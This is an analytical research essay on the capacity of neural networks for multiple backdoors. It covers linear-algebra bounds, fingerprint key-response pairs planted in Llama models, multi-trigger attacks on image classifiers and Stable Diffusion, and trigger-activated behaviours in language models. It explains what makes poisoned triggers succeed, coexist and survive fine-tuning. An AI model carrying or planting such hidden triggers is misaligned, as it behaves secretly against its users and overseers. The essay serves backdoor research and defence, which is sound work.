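A model with several backdoors doesn't need to be capable of every combination of targets. It only has to produce the combination that the attackers chose, which raises the limit. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can fit labels chosen by coin toss. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, the chance that some linear classifier gets every label right is

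$$P(N,d)=2^{\,1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $N=2d$, it is the chance of getting fewer heads than tails in an odd number of tosses, which is exactly one half. The table gives the result for $d=512$, the number of features that a ResNet-18 passes to its final layer.

| Random rules | Chance that one linear classifier fits them all |
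|---|---|
| 512 | 100% |
| 900 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1% |

The limit is sharp and close to $2d$ for large $d$, but it is an idealised count. It can overstate how many backdoors a model can hold because it treats each rule as a single point, whereas a backdoor has to work on every photograph that carries the trigger. It also leaves no capacity for the clean task and accepts a classifier that gets labels right by the slimmest margin. The count can also understate the number because it assumes fixed features, while a network that trains all its layers can change them to suit the rules. So 1,024 is neither a lower nor an upper bound for a real ResNet-18, but it indicates the rough scale for a final layer applied to fixed features.

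### Adding rules and training them together

Cover's count assumes that the learner finds the best weights for all the rules at once. But in model merging and federated averaging, each party often finds weights for its own backdoor separately, and someone else adds the results together.

In a linear model, let trigger $i$ be a random vector $t_i$ of length 1, with target $y_i=+1$ or $-1$. The weights for this rule alone are $y_i t_i$. Adding up $N$ such rules gives $w=\sum_i y_i t_i$, and the score for trigger $j$ is

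$$w\cdot t_j = y_j+\sum_{i\neq j} y_i\,(t_i\cdot t_j).$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is crosstalk from the other rules. Each term in the sum averages zero and has a variance of $1/d$, so the typical size of the crosstalk is $\sqrt{(N-1)/d}$, or roughly $\sqrt{N/d}$. With 1,000 rules and 4,096 features, the typical size is about 0.49. A rule gives the wrong output when its crosstalk has the opposite sign to the correct answer and a size greater than 1, which happens for about 2% of the rules.

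| Rules ($d=4{,}096$) | Crosstalk | Wrong outputs after addition | Do weights exist that fit every rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | Almost none | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 2% | Yes |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 16% | Yes |
| 8,192 | 1.41 | 24% | Half the time |

Joint training does better because it corrects for the crosstalk. It computes each rule's error with all the other rules in place and adjusts the weights until the errors are small. In the earlier example of two triggers with a cosine of 0.9 and opposed targets, simple addition gives scores of 0.1 and −0.1. Joint training increases the weights tenfold and brings the scores to 1 and −1. With up to $d$ independent triggers, it can remove the crosstalk completely.

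This correction makes the weight vector longer. For random triggers, the squared length of the shortest exact solution is about

$$\|w\|^2\approx\frac{N}{1-N/d}.$$

At $N=1{,}000$ and $d=4{,}096$, this is only 1.3 times what $N$ perpendicular triggers would need. At $N=4{,}000$ it is about 43 times as much, and the long weights amplify small variations in ordinary inputs. A linear model may therefore lose clean accuracy well before it reaches the number of rules it could fit.

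### Thousands of fingerprints in one language model

The largest count comes from research on proving who owns a model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 key-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Each key was a 16-token English text, such as the start of a sentence about proteins, and each response was a single token. Each pair is a minimal backdoor, because its trigger is an entire prompt and it doesn't have to work on any other input.

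An owner might want so many pairs because each test can reveal one to a thief, who can then block its key. An owner who gives differently marked copies to many customers also needs enough pairs to tell the copies apart.

The number of pairs a model can hold depends heavily on the kind of pair. When the responses were random tokens, the model's score on general benchmarks fell markedly after only 256 pairs with English keys. Nasery and colleagues suggest that a random response requires a large change to the model because the original model gave it almost no probability as a continuation of the key. They instead chose responses that were unusual but sensible. For each key, they excluded the most likely next tokens, which together had about 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the three most likely tokens that remained. The original model gave these responses an average probability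 of 1.4%.

Pairs made entirely of random tokens also lowered benchmark scores only slightly. This fits Manoj and Blum's idea that models have spare capacity outside ordinary inputs, since a prompt of random tokens is nothing like the text in the benchmarks. The damage comes from pairing an ordinary-looking prompt with a response that makes no sense after it.

The table shows results for 1,024 pairs with English keys. "Utility" is the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. "Survival" is the share of pairs that the model still answered correctly after two passes of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and replies. "Restrained" training pulled the weights back towards the original model after every step and mixed in text that the original model had generated.

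| Response | Training | Utility | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | Plain | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Restrained | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible token | Plain | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible token | Restrained | 61.1 | 77% |

Sensible responses improved both measures. Restrained training preserved more of the model's utility but made the pairs easier to forget.

Nasery and colleagues report no significant loss of utility even at 24,576 pairs when the responses are sensible and the training is restrained, although they show this only as a curve. That was the largest number they tried, and the method had not broken down by then.

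Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs, but the model may not have been able to recall all of them. With 1,024 and 4,096 pairs, recall before any further fine-tuning was about 99%. It could be lower with 24,576, because the average probability of the planted responses fell as the number of pairs rose. Nasery and colleagues attribute that drop to the restraint on the weights.

The share of pairs that survived fine-tuning also fell as the number of pairs grew, from 77% of 1,024 pairs to just over 60% of 8,192. The model still kept more pairs from the larger set, about 4,900 compared with about 790. It forgot the pairs it had learned less firmly. The probability the original model assigned to a key or a response gave little indication of whether the pair would survive.

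Fine-tuning on more Alpaca examples erased more pairs, while fine-tuning on a dataset of math problems erased fewer, perhaps because its prompts are less like the keys. These losses are ordinary forgetting rather than overwriting, since the fine-tuning added no new backdoor.

A trained network can exceed the idealised counts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features in its final layer, so a two-class linear classifier on those features could fit about 8,192 random rules. The model learned up to three times as many pairs, with many possible responses instead of two. It could do this because it has separate output weights for each token and because training also changed the earlier layers.

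### What the fingerprints cost in storage

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how much storage the pairs need. If the original model gives a response a probability of $p$, recording that response takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Nasery and colleagues' average for the sensible responses is equivalent to 7.4 bits per response. At that rate, 24,576 pairs need about 182,000 bits, or 23 kilobytes.

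The model must also recognise the keys, or it would give the planted responses to other prompts. Recognising a key while accepting only one in a billion other prompts by mistake takes at least $\log_2 10^9$ bits, or about 30. In a more pessimistic case, the model stores all 16 tokens of every key. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits and the whole key takes 272.

Published estimates of how much a language model can store vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, compared with roughly 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these figures give 16, 29 and 6.3 billion bits, and the table uses the lowest.

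| What the model stores for each pair | Bits per pair | All 24,576 pairs | Share of 6.3 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 7.4 | 0.18 million | 0.003% |
| Response and enough to recognise the key | 37 | 0.92 million | 0.015% |
| Response and the complete key | 279 | 6.9 million | 0.11% |

These percentages are rough. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity table has 6.9 million parameters, so applying their figure to Llama extrapolates it more than a thousandfold. The networks behind the 0.78 figure were also very small. But even the complete keys would fill the model only if storage per parameter were about 900 times lower than the lowest estimate.

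A pre-trained model already stores information. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised text until they were full and then began to learn general patterns instead. A model of Llama's size that has trained on trillions of tokens may have no unused storage, in which case the pairs must displace something else. Displacing 0.1% of what the model has memorised would be hard to notice in a benchmark.

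Lack of storage also can't explain why random responses did damage after 256 pairs, since at 17 bits each those responses amount to only about 4,400 bits. More likely, the changes needed to produce them also affected the model's answers to similar, ordinary sentences.

### Ten backdoors in a text-to-image model

The highest count for image generators is much smaller. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* reports ten backdoors coexisting with little loss in Stable Diffusion, which has about a billion parameters. Again, the experiment did not test a higher number.

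The image generator may have needed to learn fewer than ten separate rules. In this attack, the text encoder responds to a trigger by inserting a fixed vector into its output, and the image generator responds to that vector by producing the target. If every backdoor with the same target used the same vector, the text encoder had to learn ten triggers, but the image generator had to learn only one rule, or two in the test that mixed two kinds of target. The paper doesn't say whether the vector varied between backdoors.

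The results are also averages over the backdoors. If one of ten backdoors failed completely, an average ASR of 94% would fall by only about nine points, so a slight decline could still hide one unusually weak backdoor.

### Larger models and single backdoors

Older experiments on network size used only one backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested a backdoor in federated learning that made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They varied the width of the convolutional layers in VGG-9, a small convolutional network. The backdoor was easier to plant in a wider version of the network and harder in one half as wide.

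They found a similar pattern in LSTMs (an older type of language network) that classified the sentiment of tweets. The backdoor made the network label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. It was easy to plant when the network's internal vectors had 100 or 200 dimensions, and harder with 50 or 25. The smaller networks also did worse at their intended task.

Less suitable features are a more plausible explanation for the smaller networks' results than a shortage of storage. The backdoor adds one rule with a one-bit output, and even a single LSTM layer with 25 dimensions has about 5,000 weights. With less suitable features, the smaller networks would have needed more training to separate the chosen tweets from others. In federated learning, honest clients also keep pulling the model back towards the correct labels, so the model may never learn a backdoor that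 develops slowly.

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), which compares more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers, also suggests that larger networks are more vulnerable. VGG-19, the largest of the four networks tested, generally learned a backdoor most easily, especially when only 0.5% of the training images carried the trigger. But size doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. AlexNet was the most resistant, although it has about 60 million parameters, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and nine times as many as GoogLeNet.

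The experimenters built these classifiers from pre-trained networks and froze most of the layers. When only AlexNet's last layer was trainable, its attack success rate was close to zero. The rate rose when the last three layers were trainable, but in most tests it was still lower than the other networks' rates. AlexNet then had more than 50 million trainable weights, far more than GoogLeNet, in which little more than the last layer was trainable. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues conclude that the reason for AlexNet's resistance is "not merely its smaller capacity". They suspect its dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, but say this needs further tests.

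None of these experiments measured how many backdoors a network could hold. A large network might learn its first backdoor from 50 examples and a small one might need 500, yet both might hold a hundred backdoors if given enough examples of each. Two networks might also learn a single backdoor equally fast but differ greatly in how many they can hold.

The fingerprinting study comes closer, because it varied both the size of the model and the number of pairs. Nasery and colleagues planted up to 8,192 pairs in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and utility hardly fell in any of them. After fine-tuning, about half of the 8,192 pairs survived even in the smallest model, and with 1,024 pairs the smaller models retained more than the larger ones. None of the models had reached its limit, though, so these results don't show that capacity is independent of size.

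In a further test with 1,024 pairs, they added 0.1% more parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model and trained only those. This improved the model's utility. The extra capacity may have helped, but so may keeping all the original weights fixed.

Testing whether larger models hold more backdoors would require increasing the number of backdoors in each model until one fell below a set attack success rate (ASR) or the model lost a set amount of clean accuracy. Each backdoor would have to keep the same number of examples, the triggers would have to be easy to tell apart, and each model would need a training procedure suited to its size. Datta and Shadbolt's model-size sweep did not meet the requirements for triggers or training procedure.

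### When capacity can be the cause

A shortage of weights can't explain the failure of Datta and Shadbolt's five noise backdoors. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which could store 8.6 million bits at the lowest published rate per parameter. Recording which of ten classes each backdoor targets takes 17 bits. Even if the network memorised every coloured pixel of all five triggers, at 8 bits per value, it would need only about 68,000 bits, less than 1% of its capacity.

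The same is true of the three attackers in *Infighting in the Dark*. For three unrelated rules in 512 features, the expected crosstalk is about 0.06, too little to make any of them fail. The paper's results also show more directly that the number of backdoors is not the sole cause of failure in a network of that size, because the same type of network held three backdoors at about 99% ASR when the attackers used other triggers.

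Capacity is a more credible explanation when the trainable part of a model is small. If only the last layer is trained, the number of features limits the number of rules, and several hundred backdoors could approach that limit in a network with 512 features. Capacity is also a credible explanation when the rules conflict with the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, as the random responses to English sentences did. A model with storage for millions of rules may then hold only a few hundred. Targets more complicated than a fixed label or token may lower the limit further.

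A layer can also have more features than the backdoors can use. In both idealised counts, $d$ is the number of directions in which the triggers differ. If five noise triggers differed in only two useful directions after a ResNet-18 had averaged its responses over the image, $d$ would be 2, and Cover's limit would be about four rules rather than 1,024. Widening the network would not help if the extra features responded to all noise in the same way. That would explain why the backdoors failed in both small and large networks.

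## How task difficulty lowers the limit

The number of backdoors a model can hold depends on what each one has to do. For a classifier with ten classes and ten triggers, the table gives the smallest number of rules that would produce all the right outputs.

| Targets | Fewest rules |
|---|---|
| Every trigger gives "airplane" | 1 |
| Each trigger gives a class of its own | 10 |
| Every trigger gives the class after the true one | 10 |
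| Each trigger has its own list of targets, one per true class | 100 |

A paper could describe any of these models as holding ten backdoors, although the last model has to learn a hundred times as many rules as the first.

### From fixed labels to open-ended behaviour

*DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors with little data, treats a backdoor's target as a function $\phi$ that takes an image's true class $y$ and returns the class the attacker wants. The easiest task is to return the same class for every input. If $\phi(y)$ is always "airplane", the network only has to learn to answer "airplane" whenever the trigger is present.

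The same trigger can also require ten rules, one for each class. Number the CIFAR-10 classes from 0 to 9 and let the target for class $y$ be $\phi(y)=(y+1) \bmod 10$. Airplanes are then classified as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on, with trucks classified as airplanes. The network now has to recognise the true class as well as the trigger. Recording one of the $10^{10}$ possible assignments of targets to classes takes only about 33 bits, so storage is not the obstacle.

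A linear final layer shows what the obstacle is. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector to the features of every image, and so adds a fixed amount $c_j$ to the score of each class $j$. A fixed target needs only one large $c_j$. For the next-class rule, let $s_j(k)$ be the score of class $j$ on a clean image of class $k$, and count class 10 as class 0. Class $k+1$ has to beat class $k$ on every triggered image of class $k$:

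$$s_{k+1}(k)+c_{k+1} \;>\; s_k(k)+c_k \qquad \text{for } k=0,\dots,9.$$

If we add up the ten inequalities, every $c_j$ appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{k} s_{k+1}(k) \;>\; \sum_{k} s_k(k).$$

But the network classifies clean images correctly only if $s_k(k)>s_{k+1}(k)$ for every $k$, so the inequality can't hold, and no trigger vector works, however many features the layer has. The same contradiction arises for any rule that changes the label of every class, because following the targets from class to class eventually leads back to a class already visited. A rule with a fixed target avoids the contradiction because images of the target class keep their label. For rules that change every label, the earlier layers have to make the trigger's effect depend on the image's class.

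To apply a rule only to particular inputs, a network must tell them from similar ones, which can be easy. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) planted ten sentences at once in a next-word prediction model, each with its own chosen ending. The model gave the chosen ending at least 90% of the time for every sentence, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%. Learning all ten took longer than learning one and required a larger change to the weights.

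A backdoor is harder to plant when its chosen inputs closely resemble inputs that must keep their labels. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tried to make a digit classifier label certain writers' 7s as 1s. They chose 10, 20, 30 or 50 writers from a dataset of 3,383, and the backdoor became harder to plant as the number grew. They suggest that a network of fixed size has trouble fitting more writers. They also point out that honest clients held correctly labelled 7s from the same writers and could undo the attack, so the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

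An open-ended behaviour, such as refusing a request or changing style, can demand the most of a model because it has to write new, suitable text each time. But a pre-trained language model may already have this ability, in which case the backdoor only has to switch it on. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, one model held eight backdoors, six of which were open-ended and two of which produced fixed sentences.

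So this is only a rough order of difficulty. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) measures difficulty by a "resistance point", the share of training data that an attacker has to poison before the backdoor's accuracy reaches about halfway between its lowest and highest values. For a backdoor with one fixed label, triggered by a patch covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images. Backdoors with more complex tasks or less visible triggers needed more. Nobody has tested the order by measuring all four kinds of task in the same model.

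### One trigger with several targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, varied the number of target classes with a single trigger, a white square. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into groups and gave each group its own target. With ten targets, they used the next-class rule. The table gives the ASR of a ResNet-18 in per cent. A poisoning rate of 5% is 2,500 images, and 0.2% is 100.

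| Number of targets | ASR, 2,500 images | ASR, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 89.2 | – |
| 5 | 87.6 | 50.7 |
| 8 | 87.4 | – |
| 10 | 86.7 | 43.8 |

With 2,500 images, the largest drop in ASR came between one target and two. Going from two targets to ten lowered it by only another 2.5 points. This fits the linear argument, in which the difficulty begins as soon as the output depends on the class. The ASR for ten targets was 86.7%, only five points below the practical maximum, because a clean network recognised 91.7% of the images.

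With 100 images, the number of targets mattered much more, largely because the next-class rule has only about ten images for each source class, a form of dilution within a single backdoor.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the extended version of the paper, adds evidence from training losses. The loss on triggered images fell quickly at the start of training only when there was one target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean images, so the network was not learning the backdoor faster than its intended task.

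Wang, Tian and colleagues then changed which classes shared a target, grouping similar classes and giving each group a target whose features were far from the group's. The table shows the average gain in ASR over simple mappings, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fewest targets tested | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 | 5.8 |
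| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 | 6.4 |

Grouping helps because it makes some errors harmless. If cats and dogs share the target "truck", a network that mistakes a triggered cat for a dog still gives the right output. When every class has its own target, grouping is not possible, and the remaining gain comes from the choice of targets.

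The paper attributes the benefit of distant targets to feature interference, in which overlap between a group's features and those of its target class disrupts the learning of the backdoor. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for grouping. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, removing the grouping step lowered the score by 23.84 points, while choosing targets at random lowered it by only 0.83. With 100 targets, the drop from random choice was 7.09 points.

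Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 compared many mappings. Across 200 random mappings with two targets, better grouping correlated with higher ASR (0.514). With ten targets, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.416, which the paper describes as not statistically significant. That correlation would be highly significant with 200 mappings, so either this experiment used no more than about 22 or the paper uses "statistically significant" loosely.

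Distance may still have a real effect, because distant targets did better even though ordinary mistakes would favour nearby ones. If a network does not respond to the trigger but mistakes a cat for a dog, the error counts as a success when the cat's target is "dog". A network will seldom mistake a cat for a truck, so distant targets gain less from such errors.

The choice of trigger can also make the task harder. With five targets, small patches reached a higher ASR than patterns blended across the whole image. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that the blended patterns obscure the features the network needs to recognise the source class. They report an ASR of about 90% for the patches at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but another of their tables lists 73.0% at 0.2% and 87.7% at 1%, so "0.1%" is probably a misprint for 1%.

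They also argue that class-dependent backdoors recognise images in much the same way as the clean task does, so pruning the backdoor's neurons should no longer work. Their results are mixed, since pruning left an ASR of 79.3% with two targets but only 5.8% with ten, where the backdoor depends most on the true class.

Each of these models held one trigger, and the feature interference is between a source class and a target class. The study did not test interference between two class-dependent backdoors.

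### Several inputs near a boundary

The task in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* is much more delicate, because the same model has to classify a chosen photograph differently on two graphics processors. With one photograph, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for nearly every pair of devices. With two to four unrelated photographs, the success rate was lower but still above 50%, and with five the attack was ineffective. Each of these larger numbers was tested in 100 runs.

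If each photograph failed independently 6% of the time, all five would succeed in $0.94^5$, or about 73%, of runs. The actual drop was much larger, which suggests that the photographs interfered with one another.

An ordinary trigger only has to make the target class's score higher than the other classes' scores, so a wide range of scores works. A hardware backdoor needs a near tie between two classes, because the devices differ only in how they round their sums. In the paper's example, two processors calculated a sum whose exact value is 1 and got results that differed by about 0.0000009.

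Suppose two devices' scores for a photograph differ by 0.000001, and a weight change made for a second photograph shifts the first one's scores by 0.001. This shift would barely affect an ordinary backdoor whose target leads by 5, but it would remove the near tie because it is a thousand times larger than the difference between the devices. Even a very slight overlap between two gradients is therefore enough to cause a damaging parameter conflict. The ties were also fragile in the experiments with a single photograph, where one training step on clean data reduced the success rate to 6% or less.

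A longer search might have raised the limit, which is unlikely to come from a shortage of weights. Five near ties impose only five conditions on the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, so suitable weights probably exist, but they are hard to find. The method relies partly on trying small random changes. If a change had a 30% chance of separating the devices on one photograph, it would have only a 0.24% chance of separating them on all of five unrelated photographs, yet the amount of searching apparently stayed the same for every number of photographs.

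### Four behaviours in one language model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, used backdoors as controls for the owner of a language model. A trigger in the system prompt, the owner's standing instructions to the model, activates one of four behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests
- opening the reply in a fixed, friendly style
- naming the model's owner
- answering medical questions that the model otherwise meets with a disclaimer

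They first trained a separate model for each behaviour, using 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

When a model had only one backdoor, the behaviour appeared on 100% of triggered prompts in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour. Both exceptions were in Gemma-2-9B, where the style behaviour appeared on 94% of triggered prompts and the medical access behaviour on 82%. Without a trigger, no behaviour appeared on more than 4% of prompts.

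With all four behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly perfect activation rates. Gemma still refused, changed style and named its owner reliably, but its activation rate for medical access dropped substantially. The size of the drop appears only in a chart.

*Backdoor4Good* attributes the loss to competition for shared resources and describes a hierarchy in which strong behaviours, such as safety, can override weaker ones. The objectives conflict somewhat, because the model learns to refuse in response to one trigger and to give advice it would otherwise withhold in response to another. But Llama and Qwen kept all four behaviours with the same objectives, so the conflict alone can't explain the loss.

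The description of the test also doesn't make clear whether several triggers appeared in the same prompt. It refers to activation "in the presence of other triggers", which could mean that the model had learned the others or that the prompt contained them. If the prompt contained them, the triggers called for conflicting behaviors, and the model's failure to produce one of them wouldn't mean that the backdoor was damaged.

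Gemma may also have had too few training examples per behaviour. The number used in the combined test is not reported, so the four behaviours may have split a fixed total. Llama and Qwen needed only 10 to 20 triggered examples to learn a behaviour almost perfectly, but Gemma was more sensitive to small amounts of data, so a smaller share could have hurt Gemma alone. Training Gemma on only the medical-access backdoor, with as many examples of it as the combined run used, would show whether this was the cause.

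The model's total size is unlikely to explain this, because Gemma is larger than the two models that kept all their backdoors. The number of added LoRA weights could be a tighter limit, but no run varied it.

Gemma's medical-access behaviour was also the weakest of the 16 from the start, although the paper calls it highly reliable alone. Suppose a behaviour appears when an internal score passes a threshold, and that score varies between prompts along a bell curve. The average score is then 0.92 standard deviations above the threshold for a behaviour with an 82% activation rate, and 3.09 above it for one with a 99.9% rate. If the other behaviours lower both averages by one standard deviation, the first rate falls to 47% and the second only to 98%. The same interference could sharply reduce one behaviour's activation rate and barely change another's, even with no hierarchy between them.

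### The difficulty of the main task

A harder main task might leave a network less room for backdoors. This would lower one of the three limits on capacity, the number of rules the network can hold without losing clean accuracy, even if storage stayed the same.

Clean accuracy limits the ASR of class-dependent backdoors, but not of backdoors with a fixed target. A class-dependent backdoor's lower ASR on a harder dataset may therefore mean only that the network is worse at recognising classes. Measuring ASR only on images whose clean versions the network classifies correctly would remove most of this effect.

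Any further effect of task difficulty is hard to find in published results, because changing the dataset changes several things at once. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the class-dependent backdoors of Wang, Tian and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 but failed completely on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet's photographs are harder to classify, but each class also had fewer poisoned examples. CIFAR-10 had about 25 in each of its ten classes, while Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 images and 200 classes, had between two and three.

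The federated experiments by Nguyen and colleagues have a similar problem. In them, a third backdoor did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues warn that a backdoor that doesn't reduce clean accuracy on a small dataset may still reduce it on a large one. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't identify the cause.

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) used only one or two triggers on high-resolution datasets such as ImageNet, to reduce the demands on the network's ability to generalise. This limit was part of the experimental design, so it doesn't show that three triggers would have failed.

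Studies that change the network have the opposite problem. In the work of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, the smaller models that resisted backdoors were also worse at the main task. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies three influences on a backdoor's success (model complexity, the share of poisoned data, and the trigger's size and visibility) but does not include the difficulty of the main task.

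None of these studies varied the difficulty of the main task alone. CIFAR-100 would allow a cleaner test, because its 100 classes come in 20 natural groups of five, such as flowers and fish. An experimenter could train one network to recognise the natural groups and another to recognise 20 random groups of five classes. The photographs, the number of labels and the network architecture would be the same, but the random groups would be harder to learn. The experimenter would then plant the same fixed-target backdoors in both networks, first one at a time and then together. If the backdoors weakened one another more in the network trained on random groups, the harder task would be the likely cause.
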